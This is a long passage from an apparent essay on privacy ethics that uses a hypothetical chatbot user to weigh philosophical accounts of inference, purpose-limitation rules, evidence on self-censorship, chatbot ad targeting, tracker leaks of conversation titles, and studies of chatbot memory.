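In 1975, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people can give up their right to privacy by accident, for instance by absent-mindedly leaving a picture where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it. If they also give up their right over whatever the visitor can deduce from the picture, Karin has no grounds to complain about anything her provider deduces from her messages.

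Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs to research. She has a rare disorder that she has kept secret, and she doesn't realise that a geneticist could detect it from her DNA. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. According to Rumbold and Wilson, Annabel waived her right to privacy over her DNA but not over the disorder, because she never meant to reveal it. Karin's claim is stronger than Annabel's, since Karin published nothing.

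Rumbold and Wilson object to the deduction as well as the publicity. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set about deducing her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told nobody. They accept this odd result, but they say that people have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, and need to hold back only if they have reason to think the other person would want the matter kept private. An infringement can also be justified. Telling your family that your sister has lost her job infringes her right, but it may still be right if they can then support her. Karin's provider could defend a gentler reply in the same way.

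Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view with his Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without knowing that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers that they have. Each step was innocent, so Mainz can't see how the result could violate Smith's right to privacy.

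Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view demands too much of people. In one example, Jones loves talking about his pickup truck but wants to keep his politics private. His neighbour Tim knows that most owners of that model vote Republican, and that he won't be able to help making the connection. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would apparently have to cover his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

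This is a good objection to a duty on neighbours, but a weaker one to a duty on companies, because a provider chooses whether to build a detector, while Tim can't help making the connection. Tim is more like the language model itself, which forms an estimate of Karin's distress whether or not anyone wants it to.

The Inference Principle also covers fewer chatbot inferences than it seems to. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, but most suicide flags in a general-purpose chatbot may be wrong. He doubts, though, that a false belief could violate anyone's privacy either. The principle also requires that the original information was obtained legitimately. Mainz accepts that Tom might have obtained the answer by deception if he had asked about the dialysis to learn about Smith's kidneys, knowing Smith would not want him to. A chatbot would be doing something similar if it asked Karin how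 she was sleeping so that the company could judge what to sell her.

In *Untangling Privacy*, Skopek distinguishes losing privacy from having it violated. People lose privacy when someone learns something about them, but whether this violates their rights depends on how that person learned it. Skopek thinks many common complaints about inference and data use come from confusing the two. For example, when an employer rejects an applicant because of a health problem inferred from other details in the application, it is often a mistake to object on privacy grounds. *Privacy in Numbers* (Skopek, 2016) had already rejected the common view that big data threatens privacy, using health data as its main example.

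Skopek is a more serious opponent of the strict rule than Mainz, who concedes that a company can use a legitimate inference wrongfully, for instance to manipulate voters. Skopek denies that people have a privacy right against uses they have not consented to. But a use can be wrong without violating privacy. If a life insurer charges Karin more because of an incorrect flag, she can reasonably complain of unfair treatment, and the strict rule would protect her whether or not the insurer also violated her privacy.

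Part of the disagreement is about whether a belief can wrong anyone. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* describes a party where someone mistakes the only non-white guest for a caterer and asks them for a drink. Many people feel that the belief itself is an insult, but the paper argues that beliefs don't wrong people. Schneider (2024) takes nearly the opposite view of privacy in *Analogous Wrongs*, arguing that someone violates another person's privacy by knowing or believing something about them for an illicit reason, much as an employer discriminates by treating people badly on an illicit ground such as race.

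A company that writes "possible suicide risk" on an account has made a record that other people can find and act on. The premise is therefore easier to defend for such labels than for an inference that only changes the tone of one reply.

*Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) offers a way to defend it. Munch argues that some violations of privacy are wrong because they risk uncovering information that someone could abuse, even if they uncover nothing. Buying rat poison is harmless in itself, but it is wrong if the buyer means to poison his wife. Munch also thinks people's privacy rights limit what others may infer about them from statistics. As Mainz summarises the argument, it makes no moral difference whether you X-ray someone's safe or predict its contents just as reliably. Mainz replies that it does, because the person with the X-ray machine had no right to the information in the first place.

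Munch's point about risk doesn't depend on who is right in that exchange. By creating a label, Karin's provider exposes her to thieves, courts and the company's future owners, even if its present staff never misuse the label. But how much it exposes her depends on how long the provider keeps the label and who can access it, so the risk is as good a reason for deleting the label early as for limiting it to a single purpose.

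Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, ask when a company can justify drawing an inference. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the GDPR gives people weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than it gives over other personal data. In a summary published by the Oxford Internet Institute, they add that inferences are the least protected kind of data and perhaps the most dangerous.

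Their proposed right applies to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the chosen purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

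Karin's provider would have to give different explanations for different purposes. Her questions about sleep and her pension might be a reasonable basis for offering a helpline number, but they are a very poor basis for pricing life insurance. The proposal would therefore require a new justification for each new use, but it would not limit the inference to a single use.

The argument for a single purpose depends only on the claim that an inference can expose people to harm, which Mainz could accept. The strict rule would be an odd remedy if drawing the inference were a serious wrong in itself, because the rule still lets the company draw it.

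### Whether the user's reason sets the terms

Suppose you go on holiday and give your neighbour a key so that he can water the flowers in your back garden. The key also gives him access to your swimming pool. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates your property right if he swims in it against your wishes, even though you let him in. By the same reasoning, Karin gave the provider permission to read her messages in order to answer them, and for nothing else.

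But suppose the neighbour sees water running out from under your back door and goes in to turn off a tap. You didn't lend him the key for that, yet you would probably thank him. Your reason for lending the key rules out the swim without limiting him to watering the flowers.

Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as contextual integrity explains why these cases differ. She holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, these norms depend on the type of information, the roles of its sender, recipient and subject, and the principles governing its transfer. A doctor may send a note about your insomnia to a sleep clinic but may not send the same note to your employer. These norms come from the practice of medicine, so you don't have to state them at every appointment.

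The theory does not fit inferences perfectly. Karin never told the provider that she may be suicidal, and the provider's software can use that inference to choose an advertisement without passing it to anyone new. A defender of the theory would have to say that the norms of a setting govern how a recipient may use information as well as where it may go. That seems reasonable for a doctor, whose patients expect limits on both.

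The norms of a chatbot are much harder to identify. Karin used hers as a secretary when she wanted an email written, as a pharmacist when she couldn't sleep, and perhaps a little as a friend. The norms for sharing what she revealed depend on what the chatbot is compared to. Her troubles would stay private in a diary, but a secretary might mention them to the manager, a worried friend might ring her sister, and a search engine would show her an advertisement for pillows.

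For new technologies, Nissenbaum starts from the norms of the established setting they most resemble. A practice that breaks those norms is presumed wrong unless it serves the setting's values better. This works well for online banking, which is still banking, but less well for a chatbot whose users, as Vecchione and colleagues found, move from one setting to another without noticing. The provider could apply medical norms whenever the conversation turned to health, but it would need to make a sensitive inference to know when those norms applied.

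Relying on existing norms can also disadvantage minorities. Rumbold and Wilson imagine an English villager who shares a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, unaware that she would consider it highly private. They conclude that a reasonable expectation must go beyond the majority's norms and account for the chance that the person belongs to a minority. Karin's family might similarly see a suspicion of mental illness as a disgrace. Her provider can't know whether this is so, so it would have to treat the inference as more private than most of its users would demand.

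Companies can also change the norms. If providers keep training on consumer conversations by default for ten years, users can hardly say it surprised them. A rule that depends on expectations therefore protects people least where a bad practice has become normal.

Munch suggests basing the terms on relationships instead. He builds on the philosopher James Rachels, who pointed out that your bank balance is your banker's business but not a stranger's. Munch argues that people commit themselves to the norms of their relationships, and that others can wrong them by disregarding this commitment. Karin may treat the chatbot as a confidant, while the company treats her as a customer who has accepted its terms. If a norm counts only when both sides accept it, the company's terms probably apply. If her commitment is enough, she can hold the company to a promise it never made. The company has a weaker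 case if it designed the chatbot to sound like a confidant.

Users may also have more than one reason for speaking. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed also wanted to help others. Rumbold and Wilson discuss someone who leaves a diary of suicidal thoughts where a loved one may find it, half by accident and half in hope. Perhaps Karin mentioned the cat in the same spirit. If so, she wanted more than an answer to her question about sleep, and a rule that allowed only that answer would not respect her reasons very well.

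The premise therefore supports a presumption against unrelated uses such as the advertisement. It doesn't show that only one use is acceptable.

### Evidence of self-censorship and exploitation

Citron and Solove (2022) classify chilling effects, thwarted expectations and discrimination as privacy harms. Calo (2021), in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, divides privacy harms into the feeling of being watched and the use of information against the person it describes. Calo also points out that a privacy harm can occur without a privacy violation, so reuse can harm users even if Skopek is correct about their rights.

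Users censor themselves only if they know or suspect that the company will reuse what it learns about them, but the company can exploit them most easily when they suspect nothing.

The best-known evidence of self-censorship comes from June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a quarter within two months. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Americans mainly cut back on searches they thought might get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, searches on personally sensitive subjects fell as well.

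These studies show that people read and search less freely when they think someone is watching. But the studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, and other news may have contributed to the change. People also have more to fear from an intelligence agency than from an advertiser, so commercial reuse could have a much smaller effect.

Research on psychotherapy comes closer to Karin's situation. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. The researchers recruited only people who had hidden such thoughts, so the figure doesn't measure how common the fear is among clients in general.

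These clients feared a use intended to protect them. A ban on advertising would not reassure them, but a promise that the chatbot would do nothing except answer them might. If chatbot users have the same fear, the reuse that is easiest to defend morally may also discourage people most from confiding.

There is less evidence about chatbots themselves. Some participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* asked generic questions, which is a mild kind of self-censorship. DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many people confide in chatbots anyway, but a large number of its respondents didn't know how companies use conversations, so their openness does not show that they would accept reuse if they understood it. A direct test would be to tell randomly chosen users that the company might reuse its conclusions about them, and then compare how much they confided with how much other users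 did. None of these studies did that.

There is at least one very clear case of exploitation. In 2021, the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle US criminal charges that its employees had sold lists of consumers to fraudsters. The lists contained people who were likely to respond to letters, and the fraudsters sent them false prize notices and similar mail. Many of the recipients were elderly. Knowing who is likely to respond is harmless in most marketing, but it helped the fraudsters find people to exploit.

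The case proves that there are buyers for such inferences and that a large company was willing to supply them. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it didn't involve a chatbot. Mail fraud was already a crime, so the case can also be read as evidence that prosecutors can punish the worst uses without a purpose rule, though only after years of sales.

All this is fairly good evidence that people hold back when they fear the consequences of speaking, and that some companies will exploit what they infer, but it is only suggestive for chatbots. It also concerns particular uses, whereas the premise covers every further use. Nobody has shown that counting Karin in a national total would hurt her or make anyone else less willing to talk.

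### Whether weaker protections would be enough

Consent rules usually assume that privacy means control over information about oneself. Bambauer quotes Charles Fried and Arthur Miller expressing this view around 1970, and cites the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as a recent example. The *Blueprint* tells developers to seek people's permission and respect their decisions. But Karin can hardly control a conclusion she doesn't know anyone has drawn.

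Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that controlling your own data can't fully protect you from inferences, because companies learn patterns from many people's data and apply them to someone else. Rainer Mühlhoff makes a similar argument using the idea of predictive privacy. A company violates a person's predictive privacy if it uses other people's data to predict personal information about that person without their knowledge or against their will. For example, if a few thousand users donated conversations about their depression, a provider could build a detector that worked on everyone, including those who had refused to take part. Because individual choices can't prevent this, Mühlhoff treats predictive privacy as a collective matter.

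Mainz replies to arguments of this kind that people constantly make guesses about third parties, for instance when they assume that someone shares her friends' politics, and nobody thinks this violates her rights. Mainz sees no difference in principle when Facebook makes such guesses about people who have never joined it. That may be true of rights, but the harm depends heavily on scale. An acquaintance who guesses that Karin is depressed can't raise the price of her insurance, while a company with a detector can quickly sort millions of people.

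Solow-Niederman and Mühlhoff make a strong case against relying on consent alone, but their arguments also count against the strict rule. Limiting the label on Karin's account to one purpose would not stop the provider from using the same detector on someone else for a different purpose. If the problem is collective, the purpose limit should also apply to the trained model, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose.

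Rights to accuracy are even less useful. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the Court of Justice as holding that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate. Even if it were meant to ensure this, Karin might be the only person who could show that the inference was wrong. Ding and colleagues argue that some conclusions need people's own accounts, since messages sent late at night show that someone was awake but not that the phone kept them awake. To correct the label, Karin would have to explain her state of mind to a company she may not want to tell. Correcting errors also does nothing for people about whom the inference is true, and an accurate list of lonely widowers is worth more to a fraudster than an inaccurate one.

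The most serious alternative to a purpose rule is to prohibit harmful uses and allow all others, which fits the focus on harm and risk in Solove's *Data Is What Data Does*. Solove (2026) has since criticised attempts to draw strict boundaries around the concept of privacy, arguing that they lead lawmakers to neglect serious harms outside them.

Solove's criticism of categories applies to one part of the strict rule, its restriction to sensitive inferences. Someone has to decide whether "lonely" counts as sensitive, and a company can do plenty of damage with an inference that doesn't. But purpose limitation already regulates what a company does with data, which is what Solove thinks the law should focus on. The remaining difference is that a harm-based rule lets a company use an inference until someone identifies a harm or a serious risk of one, while a purpose rule requires the company to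 show that a new use is acceptable before it begins.

The better starting point depends on how easily harm can be found and proved. According to Citron and Solove, the law's treatment of privacy harms is an incoherent mess that leaves countless violations without a remedy. If Karin's insurance costs more because of a label she has never seen, she won't know she has anything to prove. A regulator could assess risks in advance, as Solove would prefer, and it could certainly prohibit advertising based on suicide risk without waiting for a victim. It would have more trouble with uses that nobody had thought of yet. Requiring companies to assess the risks of each new use beforehand would be close to applying the compatibility test, which already considers the consequences for the person.

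The premise therefore holds for consent alone and for rights to accuracy. It holds for a well-designed ban on harmful uses mainly when the harms are hidden or unforeseen.

### A friend, a doctor and a shopkeeper

If a friend notices from your messages that you are in distress and tells no one, hardly anyone would say the friend has wronged you, and many would think worse of a friend who noticed nothing. Rumbold and Wilson can agree, because the friend couldn't help noticing. But if the friend goes back through a year of your messages and keeps notes on your moods, that is unsettling, even if nobody else ever reads the notes. The friend means well and tells no one in both cases, so the objection must be to the searching and the recording. A provider that scans every conversation and labels the accounts resembles the friend who keeps notes.

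If a doctor treating your sprained wrist notices that you seem depressed and sells that observation to a life insurer, the sale is wrong even if the insurer loses the file and never charges you more. The example therefore supports the premise about the user's reason independently of the evidence of harm.

However, the sale also breaks confidentiality, which could explain the whole reaction. Suppose instead that the doctor tells nobody and uses the observation to talk you into expensive treatment at a clinic he owns. He has still misused the observation, even though he kept it secret. But few patients would object if he asked a colleague for advice about them, wrote the observation in their notes, or counted them in a report on how many of his patients are depressed. The norms of medicine allow a doctor a group of related uses, and the compatibility rule works the same way.

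Suppose a shopkeeper notices that for weeks you have bought little besides wine and painkillers. He asks whether you are all right and mentions that the surgery next door has a free appointment. He is using what he learned from selling you things for something else. If his purpose was to sell groceries, the strict rule would forbid him to ask, although many customers would be grateful for the question.

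Rumbold and Wilson quote Jane Jacobs's description of Joe Cornacchia, a New York delicatessen owner who looked after his neighbours' keys. They trusted him because he wished them well and took no interest in their private affairs. A customer who wanted a shopkeeper like him might stop going to a shop where the owner commented on the wine.

The shopkeeper's kindness also looks different on a large scale. In 2014, the British and Irish charity Samaritans launched Radar, a web app that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted users when someone they followed seemed to be struggling. Samaritans wanted to help, but it did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent, and someone who wished them ill could sign up as easily as a friend. A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after its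 launch.

A company can also describe almost any sales technique as help. Holder (2020) discusses a real case similar to the Working Party's pregnancy example, in which the American retailer Target estimated customers' due dates to time its coupons. A customer who needed nappies may have been glad of the coupon. But Target timed it because it expected her to spend more, whereas the shopkeeper gained nothing from mentioning the surgery.

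People's reactions to these examples seem to depend on how close the new use is to the original setting, who benefits from it, and whether someone went looking for the information, not on whether the information served exactly one purpose. However, there is more reason for a stricter rule in Karin's case, because she can't see what her provider does with its inference, whereas a customer can see what the shopkeeper does with his observation and complain to his face.

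### Which rule the premises support

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the strict rule. A user's reason for speaking can allow several related uses. The premise about harm gives no reason to forbid harmless uses. The fourth premise rules out consent, accuracy rights and bans on particular harms, but not the compatibility rule.

Supporters of the strict rule need a fifth premise, that companies can't be trusted to judge which uses are close enough to the original purpose. The table shows which rule follows from different combinations of premises.

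| What one accepts | What it supports |
|---|---|
| All four premises, and that companies can't be trusted to judge compatibility | The strict rule |
| All four premises | The compatibility rule |
| The user's reason sets the terms and weaker protections fail, but the evidence of harm is poor | The compatibility rule |
| Some reuse causes harm, but the user's reason sets no terms | The prohibited-use rule if legislators can foresee the harmful uses; otherwise the compatibility rule |
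| Only that drawing an inference can wrong or expose someone | None of the three rules, but limits on drawing inferences and keeping labels |
| Weaker protections are good enough | No new rule; better enforcement of consent and existing bans |

The fifth premise is plausible because the provider profits from many of the uses it would be judging, and neither users nor regulators can easily check its judgment. For example, Digi's forgotten test database became known because a hacker found it.

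But a company that would abuse the compatibility test could also abuse the strict rule by describing its one purpose as "to keep users safe". The strict rule would then mainly restrict honest companies, which could no longer check whether their flags were right. Its supporters therefore need a way to stop companies from defining the purpose too broadly. If regulators could do that, they might also be able to judge compatibility themselves, and the case for the strict rule would be much weaker.

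## Reuse for advertising and for memory

All three rules would probably stop an advertiser from targeting Karin because she seems suicidal. OpenAI and Meta have promised to keep advertising away from some sensitive topics. Their systems have to recognise those topics to do this, so even enforcing a ban on this use of an inference means using one. Memory is harder to judge, because many people want a chatbot to remember them.

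### From a question to an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them.

Suppose Karin asks for help choosing a pillow. The ad system first infers the topic of the conversation and what she is trying to do. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products. The system weighs these hints along with each ad's text and the page it links to. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says that a hint helps with matching but does not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

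If several advertisements match, the system holds an auction based on both price and relevance. The guide gives no formula, but in a common version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. If a pillow maker bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8 and a sleep app bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, the pillow maker wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50. A company that runs such an auction has a financial reason to predict accurately what Karin will click on.

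If a user has personalisation switched off, the system bases its predictions on the current chat and basic context such as language and general location. If it is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the advertisements the user has clicked or hidden, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI then measures whether the advertisement worked. A code in the link identifies the click, and a small tracking script on the advertiser's website, known as a pixel, stores the code and reports to OpenAI if the visitor buys something. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes a fallback for when the code is missing. The pixel collects contact details that visitors type into the site's forms and hashes them into strings that OpenAI can match without receiving the originals. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

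OpenAI can also use ad measurement to learn what its users do on other websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced the pixel's traffic on a phone and found that it sends OpenAI an identifier tied to the user's ChatGPT account, along with data about the page the user is viewing. Buchodi had observed pixels from 936 advertisers. If a mattress shop with such a pixel publishes an article about insomnia, OpenAI could learn that a user has read it, even if the user has never mentioned sleep to the chatbot.

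Advertisers can also use their own information. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises a test by the news site 404 Media, which bought advertisements in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to its users. OpenAI replied that showing advertisements specifically to people on a list requires at least 25,000 matched users, and that advertisers can't see who matched. A limit on what OpenAI may infer would not affect such a list, because the advertiser has already drawn the inference.

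The online therapy company BetterHelp used lists of this kind on Facebook. In a complaint announced in March 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep clients' health information private, but had uploaded their email addresses to Facebook to advertise to them and to find similar people. The FTC alleged that it had also passed information to Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. Each address revealed that its owner had sought therapy, because a therapy company had sent it. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order bars it from sharing health data for advertising.

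### What OpenAI and Meta have promised

Published accounts disagree about whether ChatGPT's advertisements draw on past chats, but they describe different regions at different times. Christakis reported that advertisements in the United States have been able to draw on past chats since February 2026. On 31 August, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats is not yet used. That description matches a notice OpenAI sent to European users on 15 August, which PPC Land (2026) reports announced advertisements based on the current topic and limited context, with personalisation to follow only for users who opt in. OpenAI confirms that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

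The advertisements Karin sees in Rotterdam should therefore depend on her current chat. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, bases personalised advertisements on consent and generic ones on legitimate interests. But if the current chat reveals a health condition, Article 9 would require explicit consent even for a generic advertisement based on that chat. The policy also lists time of day as a signal for generic advertisements, and a message sent at three in the morning may be enough to suggest that Karin can't sleep.

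OpenAI has loosened its rules on sensitive topics in one respect. At launch, it stated that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Since April, conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice have no longer been off limits by default under its *Ad policies*. The version of 20 November still excludes conversations involving a suicide or self-harm crisis, significant mental health distress, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

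SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, found advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested in the United States in July. This isn't evidence that OpenAI breaks these rules. As Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out, the prompts were commercial queries, and the rules protect personal health conversations.

The rules may still fail to protect Karin. When OpenAI assesses a conversation, it considers whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation and whether the subject is central to the discussion. Karin discloses no such situation, and the signs that she may be in distress are spread over two weeks. A system that analyzes only her current chat will detect that she sleeps badly and might buy a pillow. To detect possible distress, it would need the past chats that OpenAI has promised not to use for advertising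 in Europe without her consent.

The rules also restrict where an advertisement may appear, but they don't specify which conversations may be used to choose it. For example, an advertisement can't appear in a chat about grief, but neither the ad policies nor the help page states whether a memory formed in that chat may be used to choose an advertisement in a later chat about holidays.

Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select advertisements and other content on its platforms. Users can avoid this only by not using the chatbot, according to MacRumors (2025), although the policy does not apply in the EU or the UK. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on health, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*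 also lists religion. These topics closely follow Article 9, so an inference that a user is lonely or in debt may fall outside Meta's promise, whereas OpenAI's ad placement rules cover both.

### Telling the ad system about distress

To keep advertisements away from a distressed user, a company has to give its ad system some signal that the user is in distress. The strict rule allows this only if sending the signal does not count as a second purpose.

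There is a good argument that using the inference to withhold ads is a separate purpose. The provider drew the inference to decide how to answer Karin, and the ad system uses it to decide whether to sell ad space below the answer. OpenAI says its placement rules protect users' trust and help advertisers avoid unsuitable places, and the second reason has little to do with Karin's welfare. The inference also becomes available to the part of the company with the most to gain from misusing it. An ad system that can look up which users to exclude could, with a small change, target those users instead.

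The errors make this worse if the company keeps the results. Not seeing a pillow advertisement does little harm, so a cautious company could set a low threshold for flagging users. At the low threshold in the earlier example, it would withhold advertisements from about 101,000 of its million users, of whom fewer than 1,500 were at risk. If it stored these flags on their accounts, it would have a long list of people marked as suicidal, most of them wrongly. The company would also lose revenue on each flagged user, which might tempt it to raise the threshold and miss more of the users it meant to protect.

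The opposite answer is that the provider may use the inference to withhold the advertisement, because doing so serves the interest that the inference was meant to serve. Karin sees the reply and the advertisement on the same screen, and a provider that words its reply gently but leaves a sales pitch underneath has not answered her with much care. If the strict rule forbade this use, she could get a helpline number with a mattress advertisement beneath it. Withholding the advertisement is not a commercial use of the inference, just as a nurse who tells the man with the hospital shop's trolley to skip a patient's bed isn't using the diagnosis for commerce.

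The second answer is more convincing, but only for some designs. Two uses can belong to one purpose if they need the same data, retention and safeguards. To withhold an advertisement from one reply, the ad system briefly needs a yes or a no, without the user's name or the reason. Making the reply gentler requires no more than that. But if the ad system receives the reason, flags the account or counts how often it has withheld ads from each user, advertising needs different safeguards and becomes a second purpose. Likewise, the trolley man needs to know which bed to pass today but not why, and he shouldn't keep a list of the beds he has passed.

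OpenAI also withholds advertisements from conversations about gambling, politics, disasters and many other topics, so a result showing that an ad was withheld, but not why, would reveal little about the user. Its ad policies do not state whether it keeps the results of these checks.

OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to users it predicts are under 18. It bases this prediction partly on what users discuss and when they use the service. A user's age doesn't change from one reply to the next, so the company has a reason to keep the prediction, which it could also use to find teenagers.

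The company could avoid the problem by showing no advertisements to anyone. OpenAI lets people on its Free plan turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and no access to features such as image generation. This setting protects users without any inference about them, but someone in Karin's state is unlikely to look for it.

### Titles and prompts that reach trackers

Companies can also pass on what users tell them without deciding to. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They typed in prepared questions and recorded what each site sent to other companies' tracking scripts. Twenty-one chatbots leaked conversation titles, and nine leaked prompts word for word.

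Trackers routinely read a web page's title, which on a shop's site might be the name of a shoe. Many chatbots generate a summary of each conversation and use it as the page title, so a script built to count visits to product pages collects a summary of what the user confided. All nine platforms that the researchers examined more closely leaked the title when a user returned to an earlier conversation. If a chatbot gave one of Karin's chats the title "Coping with depression", the title would itself be a label, and the tracker would receive the inference without having to make it.

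The tracking companies could often tell whose conversation it was. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both. Health chatbots leaked less than the others, but one prompt they leaked was about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

Bekos and colleagues ran their tests from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so a European who refuses cookies may be better protected. The researchers could see what data reached Google, Meta and other companies, but not what those companies did with it. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers in question, and a legal chatbot fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

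Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond these tests. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examined nine prominent services and found that six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. Some services did not restrict access to conversation pages, so a company that received the address could read the whole conversation. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 chatbots shared conversation addresses or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies.

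Several of the companies whose sites leaked data had stated in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues think these companies may not have fully understood what the trackers collected. A company may break a rule about purposes without anyone having chosen the new use, so preventing such leaks also requires someone to check what data leaves the page.

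### When memory carries a conclusion into another setting

Suppose Karin has recovered by spring and asks the chatbot to write a job application. Its memory still contains a note from the winter that she was going through a crisis, so the draft says she is looking for a calmer position after a difficult period. If she doesn't notice that sentence, she will send it to the employer.

In this example, a conclusion the chatbot drew while comforting Karin has entered a setting with different norms, even though the provider has used it only to help her and has kept it from advertisers, the police and its own staff. The memory could also do harm without appearing in the text, for instance if the chatbot treated her as fragile and suggested less demanding jobs.

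*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data under the GDPR and donated it to the researchers. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, and 52% of the memories contained what the researchers call psychological information.

The researchers searched the preceding message for words such as "remember" or "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently. "Psychological information" is a broad category that includes preferences and plans. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories and emotions in only 14%, so about 7% of all memories included an emotion. Still, 35% of the participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive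 information.

Most of these memories were also disclosures rather than inferences. A language model rated 77% as stated directly by the user or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess with no consequences. An assistant that guessed the same way from Karin's question about waking at three could record that she has a sleep disorder.

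*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found signs of this in a larger study of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT again created more than 95% of memories without being asked, even though the researchers searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings. About a fifth of the 179,057 conversations contained personal health information. When ChatGPT condensed these into memories, it tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A language model classified the data here too, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

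Both studies examined memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds a picture of the user from many conversations. This makes it harder to limit an inference to its original purpose, because a conclusion drawn from ten conversations may have had several purposes or no stated purpose.

Models differ in how often they reveal remembered facts where they shouldn't. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this with *CIMemories*, a benchmark based on contextual integrity. They invented users with more than 100 attributes each and gave models tasks for which some attributes were necessary to share and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% on a single task, but its total rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when it attempted each task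 five times. Newer models may reveal less, but even a rare mistake becomes likely for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. This is a reason to control what enters memory, or to store health conversations separately, instead of relying on the model to share only what is appropriate.

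### What users want forgotten

In *What should AI forget?* (October 2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues asked 146 Americans about times they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. From 179 such incidents, they derived 15 categories of information that users would like to keep out of memory. Some, such as experiences that left the person emotionally vulnerable, go beyond the usual legal definitions of sensitive data. The study can't show how common the wish is, because the researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten.

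Many of these people needed the chatbot to know the information at the time. Existing controls serve them badly because users must either choose a temporary chat before they begin or search for the memory afterwards. When Karin first asks about her sleep, she has no reason to think she will want the conversation forgotten.

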